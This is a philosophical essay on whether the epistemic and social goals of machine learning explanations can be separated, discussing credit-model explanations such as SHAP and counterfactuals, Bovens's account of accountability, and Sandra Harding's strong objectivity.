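# Can the epistemic and social goals of machine learning explanations be separated?

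## What people ask for when they ask for an explanation of a model

An explanation of a machine learning model is an account of how the model works or why it gave a particular output, in terms a person can follow. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models to help decide who gets credit, treatment or bail. People who ask for explanations usually have both an epistemic goal, which is to know or understand something, and a social goal, which concerns how people treat one another. Social goals include fairness, being able to contest a decision, and holding someone accountable for it.

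Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the epistemic and social goals of explanations can be separated. In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) described the goals as intertwined, since a demand for an explanation is often "part of an ethical demand for greater accountability or transparency". They also drew on the philosopher Sandra Harding's remark that the explanations modern science favours have not been the best ones for every project. Others reply that people's reasons for wanting an account of a model don't affect whether it is true.

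### Trained models and opacity

A programmer who writes a lending rule by hand knows what the rule is. A lender that uses machine learning starts instead with records of past loans, each listing some facts about the borrower (the inputs, or features) and whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns that predict repayment and produces a trained model, a mathematical function that takes a new applicant's features and returns a score. The lender sets a pass mark and refuses applicants who score below it.

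The function can be short enough to write on a card, or it can be something like the ensemble of several hundred decision trees that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses as its example of a bank's credit model. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant (is income above £28,000? any missed payments this year?) that ends in a number. In a gradient-boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects some of the error that the earlier trees left, and the model adds up all the numbers. Most people could read one such tree, but nobody can hold several hundred in mind and see how a change in income would affect the total.

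A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it works. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term "black box" both to functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that are proprietary. The two need different remedies, because disclosing a function ends its secrecy but does not make it simple enough to understand.

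A model can be hard to make sense of even when it is no longer opaque. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and interdependent that people cannot practically inspect them. They call it nonintuitive when a person can see the rule but cannot sensibly explain why it should hold. Suppose a lender's records show that people who apply on Tuesdays repay less often, and the model lowers their scores. An applicant who reads that rule knows why the lender refused her, but she could still fairly complain that nobody had given her a good reason.

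### What the main kinds of explanation offer

The most direct course is to use a model that people can read, in which case the model is its own explanation. Take an invented lender whose whole model is

score = 2 × (income in thousands of pounds) − (percentage of credit limit in use)

with a pass mark of 40. An applicant who earns £30,000 and uses 50% of her credit limit scores 60 − 50 = 10, and the lender refuses her. Rudin argues that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use readable models (more capable ones than this), and that where the data consist of meaningful features, such models often predict about as well as black boxes do.

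A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 and would have received an offer with £45,000. In the invented model, the same raise would have got her the loan (90 − 50 = 40), but so would cutting her credit use from 50% to 20% (60 − 20 = 40). Wachter and colleagues accept that there are often several counterfactuals, and that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one, because some things are easier for a person to change than others. Their method does not require the lender to explain the model's internal logic.

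Feature importance methods give each input a number to say how much it mattered. For a model that is a plain sum, the obvious figure is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and some comparison value. SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value from game theory, gives that same figure for such a model when the comparison is with the average, as Hancox-Li and Kumar note. The choice of comparison turns out to matter a good deal. Suppose the lender's other applicants look like this:

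| Comparison group | Average income | Average credit use | Points lost through income | Points lost through credit use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | £34,000 | 30% | 8 | 20 |
| Applicants just above the pass mark | £43,000 | 42% | 26 | 8 |

The main reason for the refusal is heavy credit use when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but low income when the applicant is compared with people who only just passed. Both rows describe the same model and the same applicant.

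This happens with real credit models too. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes an applicant with a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and 53% of her revolving credit in use. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When she was compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers, and whose average credit use was 27%, her revolving credit use contributed most. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), official US guidance gives lenders both of the comparisons in the table as examples and requires neither.

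These figures are local explanations, which concern one applicant. A global explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general, and the two can emphasize different factors. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts half its weight on income overall, while credit history decides a particular application.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) reports that lenders commonly use SHAP or LIME to explain ensembles of several hundred trees. LIME fits a simple stand-in model around the case in question. These after-the-fact explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what the model actually does, even when they agree with its outputs. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. A stand-in that used race could reproduce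 most of the predictions, because race correlates with both, but it would misdescribe how the model computes them.

### Three people ask why

Now give the refused applicant a lender that uses the large ensemble, and let three people ask why it turned her down.

Wachter and colleagues list three things the applicant herself may want: to understand why the lender reached the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what she could change to get a different result. Only the first is purely a wish to know. An answer can serve one aim and fail another. "Earn £45,000" helps her plan, but to contest the refusal she would need to find out whether the lender had her income right, or whether it counted something it should not have. Selbst and Barocas think most of the value of counterfactuals lies in helping people plan, and they object that this shifts responsibility for bad outcomes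 from the system's designers to the people it affects. They also discuss a motive missing from the list, respect, which can make an explanation owed to a person whether or not she can use it.

The lender's data scientist asks why in case the model has picked up an accidental pattern in the data. In the best-known example, which Selbst and Barocas recount, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of pneumonia risk associated asthma with a lower chance of death. The records did show this pattern, because asthmatic patients went to hospital earlier and doctors treated them faster. A hospital that relied on the model to decide who could safely go home would have sent away patients who needed care. A credit model can contain the same sort of mistake, and the data scientist wants to find and fix it. This is the closest of the three questions to curiosity about a mechanism, though even here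 somebody will have to answer for the bad loans if the model is wrong.

A regulator is likely to care less about one applicant than about the pattern of decisions, such as whether the lender refuses members of some group more often than their finances warrant. For the regulator, the social goal comes first. US lenders have had to state reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* quotes the rationale for the rule: "Only if creditors know they must explain their decisions" would the law effectively discourage discrimination. On that theory, the duty to explain deters some discrimination before anyone reads an explanation.

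Research on explanation also mixes epistemic and social goals. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most work on explainable AI aims to let people assess whether an automated decision is justified. An explanation that suits one person may also be useless to another. Hancox-Li and Kumar point out that a list of important features can help a data scientist improve a model but do nothing for a refused customer if she cannot change the top features. Górski concludes that no single explanation will suit developers, auditors, oversight boards and clients. This does not yet show that the goals are inseparable, because people with different purposes could be asking for different truths about the same model.

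### Accountability, and what it is that needs explaining

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 study of European public bodies, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge its behaviour, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. This meaning is narrower than the word's frequent use as loose praise for an institution, and it applies equally well to a private lender. In a companion paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a mechanism and distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue that an official or organisation may possess.

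In the loan case, the lender is the actor and the regulator is the forum. The lender must give an account of its refusals. The regulator can ask why the lender relied on a certain data source, find the practice unlawful, and impose a fine. Bovens treats every part of this as necessary. If nobody can question the lender, it is merely issuing statements. If it could never face consequences, it is providing information without commitment, although Bovens acknowledges that some scholars would still call that accountability. The consequences can be informal, and they only have to be possible.

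Transparency is the availability of information about a system or the organisation that uses it. Bovens regards open information as a very important prerequisite for accountability, but not as sufficient, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it. For example, a lender that posts its model online is transparent even if no one examines the model.

An actor in Bovens's sense is a person or an organisation, so the model cannot be the party that answers. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) similarly argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that handing technical judgement to an AI system does not by itself determine who should answer for the consequences. If a data vendor, a modelling team and a manager all had a part in the refusal, it may be hard to say who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and notes that courts and regulators often avoid it by holding the whole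 organisation to account.

"Explain the decision" is therefore ambiguous. It may be a request to explain how the model computed a score of 10 from this applicant's details. It may also be a request to explain the lender's conduct, including why it used a model at all, why it chose these data, and why it set the pass mark at 40. Even a thorough study of the formula won't reveal why the pass mark is 40. Selbst and Barocas argue that people who want to know whether a model's rules are justified must look at the process behind it, including the options that its developers considered and dropped. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, also consider the society that the data come from. They discuss a healthcare algorithm that relies on patients' past costs and underestimates the risk for a racial group whose members had been unable to afford care. An explanation that named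 "past costs" as the important feature would be accurate, but it would leave out why those patients' costs were low.

Górski uses a comparison to judges to distinguish computation from conduct. People expect a judge to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to report which neurons fired, and Górski thinks a bank's customers should expect the same. The comparison works up to a point, but a litigant would have a grievance if the written reasons had nothing to do with how the judge decided. So would an applicant whose lender gave a respectable justification for a score that was in fact based on something else.

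### Three senses of "separable"

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once "separable" has a definite sense.

The goals are separable in meaning if a person can state each without mentioning the other. The data scientist can ask which inputs lowered the score without mentioning fairness. The regulator doesn't need to mention decision trees to ask whether the lender is accountable for its refusals.

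The epistemic and social goals are separable in judgement if people can judge whether an explanation meets the epistemic goal without relying on social values. Two auditors with opposed ideas of fair lending might both check and agree that credit use lowered the applicant's score by 20 points relative to the average applicant.

The epistemic and social goals of explanations are separable in practice if someone can achieve one without the other. For example, a lender's staff might work out exactly how their model behaves without ever being accountable to anyone for it.

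Answering the question in one sense does not answer it in the others. Separation in meaning is the easiest to grant and proves the least, since two aims can have distinct definitions and still be impossible to pursue apart. The harder cases concern separation in judgement. The auditors agree about the 20 points because they have already settled on all applicants as the comparison group. Whether that was the right group is a separate question, and it is not obvious whether that question is about the model or about what the lender owes the applicant.

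There are four main views on whether the epistemic and social goals can be separated. Hancox-Li and Kumar hold that explanation methods intertwine them, because design choices that look neutral suit some purposes and people better than others. A second view is that social values shape even the standards for judging whether someone has understood a model. Defenders of separation answer that finding out how a model works and holding its owner to account are separate tasks, and that either can be done without the other. A fourth, intermediate view is that the purpose of an explanation is a social choice, but its accuracy doesn't depend on what people want. Zhu and colleagues come close to this last position, writing that adequate understanding depends on the recipient, the object and the purpose, but that "what is true does not depend on the recipient's preferences".

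## Harding's claim about the explanations science favours

Sandra Harding (1935–2025) was an American philosopher who tried to explain how scientists could follow the rules of good research and still publish false claims about women. In a tribute in Signs' *In Memoriam*, a colleague credits her with leading the argument that feminist criticism made science more solid. Hancox-Li and Kumar quote her remark in *Strong objectivity* (1995) that the kinds of explanation modern science favours "have not always been the most effective ones for all projects". Her two examples of such projects were achieving environmental balance and "preventing chronic bodily malfunctions".

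Harding did not say that these explanations were false. A true explanation can be ineffective, because effectiveness depends on what someone wants to do with it. For example, a farmer who wants a better harvest may only need to know that a pesticide kills insects by blocking an enzyme in their nerves. Someone trying to keep a river healthy also needs to know where the pesticide goes after rain and what it does to the fish. Similarly, an account of how cells stop responding to insulin helps a company develop a drug for type 2 diabetes, but a city that wants fewer new cases would probably get more use out of an account of food prices and working hours.

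Those illustrations are invented, but Harding's own writing contains a similar case. Harding (2019), in *Stronger Objectivity for Sciences From Below*, complains that doctors treated depression in women with drugs such as Valium when its causes were mostly oppressive social relations. This complaint goes further than the remark, since it suggests that doctors had overlooked the main causes, not just that they had picked the less useful of two good explanations.

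The 1995 article is about objectivity more than explanation. Philosophers had asked people to choose between objectivity and relativism. Harding asked instead how to update the idea of objectivity so that researchers could keep using it. Her answer, strong objectivity, draws on standpoint theory, the view that research starting from the lives of marginalised people can reveal what dominant groups miss. She hoped strong objectivity would help block "might makes right" in the sciences.

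### How a whole field can share a mistake

Scientists guard against bias partly by repeating one another's work. If a researcher's politics or hopes have tilted a result, a team with different politics may well get a different answer, and the difference gives the tilt away. Harding accepts that this works for values on which researchers differ. It fails for values that they share, and a little arithmetic shows why. Think of each team's result as a sum:

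result = true value + error common to all teams + error peculiar to this team

Suppose a community gets 30% of its food from hunting, and five teams of anthropologists estimate the figure. All five talk only to men, who overstate it by 35 points, and most of the teams also make small errors of their own. They report 63%, 64%, 65%, 66% and 67%. Comparing the reports exposes these errors and averaging removes them, but the average is still 65%. A sixth team that talked only to men would make everybody more confident of the wrong number.

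The figures are made up, but the case follows one of Harding's. Harding reports that most anthropological accounts of non-Western societies were based on male anthropologists interviewing and observing men, and that anthropologists thought hunting was the everyday source of food in hunter-gatherer societies. In fact, people there lived mainly on seeds, berries, greens, roots and the small mammals and birds that women caught, and the men's kills were an occasional treat. Economists similarly defined work in a way that left out housework, care for children and other relatives, and a good deal of part-time and seasonal labour.

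Many feminist scientists blamed such results on carelessness and thought that applying existing methods more strictly would correct them. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, calls this view spontaneous feminist empiricism and thinks it identifies only part of the problem. Much of the offending work met the standards of its discipline, which governed how researchers test hypotheses. Philosophers of science mostly held that no rational method could govern how researchers choose problems, define concepts or come up with hypotheses. An anthropologist who never thinks to ask what the women bring home has no hypothesis about it to test. Harding adds that if a research community excludes women and African Americans, it is not plausible that the remaining members, who benefit from sexism and racism whether or not they mean to, will notice the sexist and racist assumptions in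 their work.

Her remedy is to start research from a different social position. She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who began with women's work caring for the bodies of children, old people, the sick and men. To the men it frees for abstract and managerial tasks, this work looks like part of nature. A researcher who starts from the women's daily lives will ask why a society gives this work mainly to women and how this affects the economy, the state and the family.

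Harding qualifies this proposal more carefully than her critics sometimes acknowledge. The questions come from marginalised lives, but the answers may lie elsewhere, for example in policymakers' decisions. Starting from those lives does not guarantee an objective result. A researcher also does not have to belong to the group, and Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx did not do factory work. In the later chapter, she says that claims made from a marginalised standpoint are as open to correction as any others, and that she dropped the phrase "epistemic privilege" because it had misled readers on this point.

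The resulting standard, strong objectivity, requires researchers to examine both individual bias and their community's shared values and interests as critically as they examine the things they study. The two auditors who agreed about the refused applicant's 20 points had made the same choice of comparison, not the same mistake, but their agreement is still no evidence that they chose well.

### Objectivity without neutrality

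Harding thinks that neutrality is both too weak and too strong a standard of objectivity. It is too weak because in practice researchers remove only the values on which they differ. It is too strong because it condemns every social value, including democracy-advancing values, which Harding holds have systematically led to less partial and less distorted beliefs than others have.

Harding keeps the older ideal of fairness. She holds that objective research is fair to the evidence, to one's critics, and to the severest criticisms one can imagine. She also wants to preserve the distinction between how a group would like the world to be and how it is. This matters for whether epistemic and social goals can be separated, because someone who maintains that distinction cannot treat an explanation as correct just because it serves a good cause.

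Harding considers an alternative to her position that keeps neutrality as the goal and treats starting from marginalised lives as a better method of reaching it. She objects that this wrongly suggests that ideas can escape their place in history and that only false beliefs have social causes. She also finds it at least odd to use political values to produce research and then insist that the results be free of them.

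This last reply is not very convincing. A company's shareholders might hire an auditor who distrusts the managers, because a suspicious person looks where a friendly one would not. Her distrust helps her discover that £2 million is missing, but an accountant who admires the managers can check her figures. Values can be indispensable for finding an error and play no part in confirming it. Harding's point about history is better. She says that even research that has been through her procedure will make assumptions that later generations will notice. That is a good reason for modesty about results that have passed every available test, but it is less clear that it shows the tests themselves depend on social values.

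Harding holds that we can give up neutrality and still judge one account better than another. She accepts sociological relativism, the observation that different people believe different things, but rejects judgmental relativism, the doctrine that no standard can decide between those beliefs, which she calls anathema to any scientific project. Scientists once claimed that women's biology suits them to motherhood and makes them unfit for government. To Harding, that claim and the feminist denial of it are no more equally true than the claims that the earth is flat and that it is round, and they conflict in the same way. Her later popular essay, *The myth of pure science*, starts from the premise that nobody wants biased research that gives inaccurate accounts of nature and society.

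Her later statements are somewhat harder to reconcile. Harding allows the label "principled relativism" for her view, since she expects deeply conflicting claims to persist, each with evidence that looks impeccable to those who hold it. Yet Harding (2015), in *After Mr. Nowhere*, says that every research discipline has reliable standards for evaluating claims. She also says that the standards of these same disciplines let sexist assumptions through. One way to reconcile the two is to say that the standards were good enough for researchers to recognise a correction once somebody proposed it, but did not prompt anyone to propose it. This fits the anthropological case well, since researchers needed a new question before they looked at what women gathered, but ordinary observation then settled the matter.

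### Three readings of the remark

On the plainest reading, Harding's remark means that different projects need different explanations. Which explanation is most useful then depends on the project, but it doesn't follow that an explanation's accuracy does, since accuracy is how well the explanation describes its subject. For example, two people who disagree about what lenders owe their customers can both run the model and check that an income of £45,000 would have got the refused applicant her loan, whether she wants to make plans or contest the refusal.

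So the claim that projects differ is compatible with judging accuracy apart from social values once someone has fixed the project. An argument that the two are inseparable in judgement needs another premise. One possible premise is that accuracy itself varies with the project, in which case A should have included P from the start. The loan example gives this some support, because the main reason for the refusal depended on the comparison group, but that dependence disappears when the analyst writes the group into the statement. A more promising premise is that the epistemic goal is understanding rather than accuracy, and that an explanation which leaves out what matters does not provide understanding, however accurate it is. Harding's remark does not supply either premise.

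The word "favoured" also suggests that social interests shape the explanations a science develops. Harding believed this, arguing that because research is expensive, its assumptions tend to be those of groups that can get funding. Her medical example is fair because it includes the successes. Western medicine has served nearly everybody in its work on communicable diseases, since a king can catch measles as easily as his slave can. It has done worse where it concentrated on illnesses that mostly affect the rich, or produced remedies that only the rich could afford.

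If this is right, research can produce only true explanations and still leave some people ignorant of what they most need to know. The epistemic and social goals would then be hard to separate in practice, at least for those people, because they would need more say over research before they could get that knowledge. But this dependence comes from how research is funded and organised, so in a particular case a generous or curious funder could provide the knowledge without giving them more say.

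The choice of research topics can also affect how explanations are judged. Harding remarks that scientific method can only show a claim to be less false than the rivals researchers have tested so far. If social interests decide which rivals get developed, they affect which claim is judged best. An explanation can look excellent because nobody has funded work on a better one. This argument seems sound, but it only undermines the verdict that an explanation is the best one, not the verdict that it fits the evidence better than a particular rival. People who study a trained model are also better placed than most scientists to test rival explanations, since they can often change an input and see at once what the model does, though they still have to think of which input to change.

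The most ambitious reading is that no standard for explanations is free of social values. Of the three readings, only this one would directly rule out separability in judgement, and it needs the most support from outside the remark. Harding provides some of that support by claiming that beliefs common to a whole culture act as evidence at every stage of inquiry, from selecting problems to interpreting data and deciding when to stop. Harding also draws on history, citing Sheila Jasanoff's comparison of how three countries try to ensure that decisions about biotechnology are objective. In Germany, where the memory of fascism is strong, scientific leaders want every kind of stakeholder represented when researchers design a study. In England, the emphasis is on putting very experienced scientists of good character in charge. Americans prefer numerical risk assessment, partly because their disputes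 so often go before a jury.

These are real differences in whom or what people trust to deliver an objective answer, and they would be hard to explain without mentioning politics. But a seed that causes an allergic reaction in Munich will presumably cause one in Manchester. Harding qualifies her claim by adding that the three countries may differ in their practices for reaching objectivity rather than in their standards of it.

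Showing that every standard for explanations has a social history would also leave open whether a person has to rely on a social value to apply one. Double-entry bookkeeping developed among merchants who wanted it for commercial reasons, but a monk who despises commerce can use it to check that the books balance. Of the stages that Harding lists, the decision about when to stop looks the most likely to require a social value, because how much evidence is enough may depend on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. She mentions this decision in passing and does not develop it into an argument about standards.

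### Guns, medicines and the motives behind research

In *After Mr. Nowhere*, Harding argues that research can start from a political commitment and still be reliable, though her opponents often assumed otherwise. Guns designed by nationalists can still hit their targets, she points out, and medicines can still work when their makers hoped to get rich. She asks why research for social justice cannot count as objective if research for armies and drug companies can. She does not claim that motives are always harmless. Some social values do reduce reliability, and some research done in the name of justice is poor.

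This is an effective defence of feminist research. It also counts against anyone who would keep the epistemic and social goals apart by banning social motives from research. However, on the question of judgement, it seems to support those who think the goals can be separated. The argument only works if people can tell whether a gun is accurate without sharing its maker's values. A pacifist and a general can agree about where the bullet went. If they could not, Harding would have no grounds for saying that the general's motives did not affect the gun's accuracy.

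Philosophers who defend the narrower form of the value-free ideal can therefore accept everything Harding says about guns. They hold that non-epistemic values (moral, political or practical considerations that are not themselves signs of truth) should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a claim. This places no limit on why people do research or what they choose to study. But the objectivists Harding criticises want to eliminate social values from the whole research process as well as from its results, and the gun example is good evidence against them.

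Harding could reply that what counts as "working" is a social matter. A medicine may work for men and not for women, or relieve a symptom at a price few patients can pay, and when the company calls it effective, it hides a decision about whose health to measure. This is true, and anyone assessing an explanation of a model should likewise ask whom it works for. But once the description is complete (effective in adult men, at this dose, against this symptom), people with different politics can check it. Her reply therefore leads back to the view that purposes are social choices and accuracy is a separate matter.

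The gun example may also make social motives look safer than they usually are. An army that buys inaccurate guns loses battles, so it has a strong interest in finding out the truth about them. A lender that has to explain a refusal may lose nothing if its explanation is flattering and wrong. Social motives are probably least dangerous when whoever has them also suffers from the errors, and lenders often don't suffer from errors in their explanations of credit decisions.

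Harding's *Objectivity for Sciences from Below* shows that she wanted to pursue epistemic and social goals together. Its abstract describes strong objectivity as "an inherently social and political project" that aims at science for social justice movements as well as more reliable results. But a programme with two goals may achieve only one of them. For example, a movement might gain a true explanation of why its members are poor but no power to do anything about it.

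### Objections to standpoint theory

Susan Haack, a philosopher who defends a more traditional account of evidence, calls strong objectivity "preposterous", according to Times Higher Education's *Disputed grounds for knowledge*. She is willing to grant that only a slave has real insight into the relation between master and slave, but asks what this has to do with particle physics.

Harding answers first that physicists never encounter electrons untouched by human concerns, because they observe and criticise with concepts inherited from earlier generations of scientists. Her second answer, in the later chapter, is that the more abstract sciences can also benefit from questions that come from elsewhere, though she concedes that they will not show obvious social features. Neither answer includes a case in which starting from marginalised lives changed a result in particle physics, so Haack's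 objection stands for that sort of science. But it does not refute Harding's remark, whose examples were health and the environment.

A credit model falls between the two. The function that turns an applicant's details into a score is as impersonal as anything in physics, and it is difficult to see how a person's social position could change the result of 60 − 50. But people decided what to count as income and as a missed payment in the records behind the model, and someone who has lived on irregular wages may notice a problem with those decisions that the lender's staff have not. Haack's objection is therefore strong when standpoint theory is applied to the arithmetic, but weak when it is applied to the data.

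In a 1994 critique of Harding's epistemology, the philosopher of science Cassandra Pinnick argued that it does not avoid the familiar problems of relativism. She has also complained that standpoint theorists have little empirical evidence that their approach produces better research. As noted above, Harding replies to the charge of relativism that some social positions are better starting points than others, and that critics must defeat the arguments for this before the charge can succeed.

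The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Harding offers many impressive cases in which feminist researchers corrected an error, but she chose them with hindsight. They show that starting from women's lives can work. To show that it works better than the alternatives, someone would also have to count its failures and compare them with those of researchers who started elsewhere. Defenders of the value-free ideal have not produced such a comparison either.

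A related difficulty is deciding which values research communities should include. Harding does not want them to seek out white supremacists or neo-Nazis for the sake of diversity. She says researchers already know these groups' assumptions all too well, and that those assumptions are part of what strong objectivity is meant to remove. Most readers will agree, but she needs a principle for excluding these groups. She could say that democratic values are better for research by definition, but then her claim that they produce less distorted beliefs is empty. If she says instead that they are better as a matter of fact, someone must be able to judge how distorted a belief is without relying on those values.

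Harding clearly intends the second. She writes that some feminist accounts themselves distort relations of race, class or sexuality, and that the idea of objectivity helps people decide which accounts distort them less. To use it this way, feminists who disagree about politics need some common ground for comparing their accounts with the world. This does not prove that the comparison is free of all social values, since all the parties might share some. But it does mean that Harding cannot both rank the accounts and hold that each is correct relative to its own politics.

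Standpoint theorists have made some of the other criticisms themselves. Harding reports Uma Narayan's point that Western feminists developed the theory in opposition to positivism. Narayan argues that Indian feminists may need other tools, because positivism has never dominated research in India as it has in many Western countries. Harding agrees that her method cannot be the only useful one. Alison Wylie, in *Why Standpoint Matters*, describes a dispute in which some participants doubt that standpoint theory is a single theory, and suspect that Harding's classification of feminist epistemologies created it.

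That leaves room for versions of standpoint theory whose standard of success is less political. Kukla (2008) describes objectivity in the broadest sense as "epistemic accountability to the real", and presents standpoint theorists as holding that different standpoints give different, and sometimes better, access to objective truths. "Accountability" here means that beliefs must be judged against the facts, whereas in Bovens's sense one party must answer to another. On this version, a refused applicant may be better placed than the lender to notice that its records misstate her income, but she is right because her payslip shows a different figure.

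## The view that the two goals are intertwined in explanation methods

Hancox-Li and Kumar apply ideas from Harding and other feminist philosophers to feature importance methods. These methods consist of formulas and theorems, so they are a surprising place to look for social values. Their paper was the only one in analytic philosophy on the values in algorithm designers' decisions that Stinson (2022) knew of when writing about biased algorithms in *Fuck the Algorithm*.

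Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who demand an explanation of a model often want accountability as well as knowledge.
2. Much of the worth of such an explanation lies in its practical use, which varies with the person and the setting.
3. A property that makes a method good for one use may make it worse for another.
4. So a researcher who calls a property "desirable" without saying for whom has favoured some uses over others and hidden the choice.

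The second step is meant to distinguish explanations of models from most of natural science. Hancox-Li and Kumar accept that scientists judge many hypotheses partly by how well they fit with existing theory. An account of how stars form can be worth having even if nobody ever uses it, but few people want an account of a lender's credit model for its own sake. This is true, but usefulness generally depends on accuracy. An explanation that points to the wrong input doesn't help a data scientist find a mistake in the model. Hancox-Li and Kumar don't deny this. They reject complete relativism and allow that some views are "less false" than others.

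They object to researchers arguing about apparently neutral properties without discussing the values involved, not to values in methods as such. Stinson gives an example of how a neutral-looking rule can favour some people. Alphabetical order is harmless when it decides which queue people join at a conference, because nothing scarce depends on it. But when Toronto-area school boards were short of teachers, they used it to assign online pupils to classes, and children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons.

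Hancox-Li and Kumar find mostly epistemic values in feature importance methods, meaning preferences about what makes knowledge good. These include preferences for methods that apply everywhere, for explaining a model in isolation, and for software that works with any model. A preference for generality, for example, does not by itself favor lenders over borrowers. To connect these values with social goals, Hancox-Li and Kumar also have to show that the values serve some people better than others, which is the harder part of their case.

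### The turn to prediction

Hancox-Li and Kumar begin with history to show that today's standards could have been different. Statisticians used to measure the importance of variables mainly to decide which ones to drop. They wanted a smaller model that was more likely to describe something real. Hancox-Li and Kumar trace the change to Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley who developed some of the best-known methods for building decision trees.

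Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume that nature produces the data by a process of a certain form, such as a linear equation plus noise, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman joined the second culture during thirteen years as a consultant, working on problems such as forecasting ozone in Los Angeles and identifying submarines from sonar. He concluded that accuracy on new data was the test of a good model.

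Breiman measured a variable's importance by shuffling its values and counting how many more mistakes the model made. In a medical model, for example, each patient would be given somebody else's blood test result. Hancox-Li and Kumar complain that this only simulates removing the variable. The method doesn't rebuild the model without it, because Breiman's forests of decision trees could handle any number of variables and he had no wish to drop any. They add that methods of this kind lasted partly because they needed little computation, worked with every model and were easy to explain to users.

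In one of Breiman's own examples, which variables seem important depends on the model. He had records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for each, and wanted to predict who would survive. With logistic regression, a standard data model, the error rate was 17.4% and variables 7 and 11 ranked as most important. With a random forest, the error rate was 12.3% and variables 12 and 17 ranked as most important. A forest that used only variable 12 had an error rate of 14.3%, as did one that used only variable 17, and using both was no better. The two variables were highly correlated, so either could replace the other.

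It is unclear whether variable 12 is important, because a model can do without it as long as it has variable 17, but losing both would hurt its accuracy. Brad Efron, who commented on the paper, asked in what sense any of these variables was "important". Another commentator, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, thought that for any accurate model in which some input matters, one could build an equally accurate model without that input. Breiman conceded in his reply that importance did not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition.

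Hancox-Li and Kumar suggest that without the social factors behind Breiman's thinking and his standing in the field, discussions of feature importance might have been more pluralistic. This is plausible but hard to test, and it makes him sound less interested in truth than he was. He said statistics had two goals, to predict and to get information about how nature connects inputs with outputs, and he thought that a model which predicted better gave more reliable information. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote. A reassessment on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020) concludes that both of his cultures aimed to describe data, one with interpretable models and the other without, rather than to find causes.

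A method's origins in government consulting also wouldn't make its results wrong. But the history does support the claim that "important" had several meanings from the start, and that some of them spread partly because they were convenient.

### Universal axioms

Hancox-Li and Kumar first criticize the practice of deriving explanation methods from axioms. Researchers list properties that they think any good explanation should have, then prove that only one method has them all. This approach is sensible because it is hard to tell whether an odd-looking explanation comes from a faulty method or a model that really is odd, and a proof doesn't depend on how the explanation looks.

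SHAP is the best-known result of this approach. It uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work. Suppose that the members of a team join one at a time, and that each gets credit for the amount by which the team's earnings rise when she arrives. That amount depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of arrival:

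φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(members before i, plus i) − v(members before i)]

Here φᵢ is the share of member i, n is the number of members, v(S) is what a team S would earn, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

In SHAP the members of the team are the model's inputs, and the earnings are the score. The shares then satisfy an additivity axiom:

f(x) = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

where f(x) is the applicant's score and the baseline is the model's average score. Each point of difference between the applicant and the average goes to some input, and no point goes to two.

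Papers call this axiom "completeness" or "local accuracy". Game theorists use "additivity" for a different rule, that a player's share of two games combined must equal the sum of her shares in each. Kumar's earlier paper with Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), quotes a textbook that calls the game theorists' rule "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than Shapley's other axioms. Hancox-Li and Kumar repeat the remark, but it is not an objection to requiring the numbers to add up to the score.

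They object that this requirement suits some models much better than others. In a weighted sum, each input makes a separate contribution. In many machine learning models, however, inputs interact, so the effect of one depends on the value of another. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and each have an average of zero. If an applicant has the values 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets a share of 5. Each would also get 5 if the values were 2 and 5. The shares add up to the output, but a person reading them would learn almost nothing about the multiplication.

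In another of their examples, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so her input gets a share of +2. She might conclude that raising x further would raise her score, but 2 is the maximum, so any change to x would lower her score.

Researchers also build additivity into how they grade explanations. Hancox-Li and Kumar describe a metric that its inventors call faithfulness. It measures how closely the sum of the numbers for each group of inputs tracks the effect of replacing the whole group at once. An explanation can therefore score badly because the model contains interactions that no list of separate numbers could capture.

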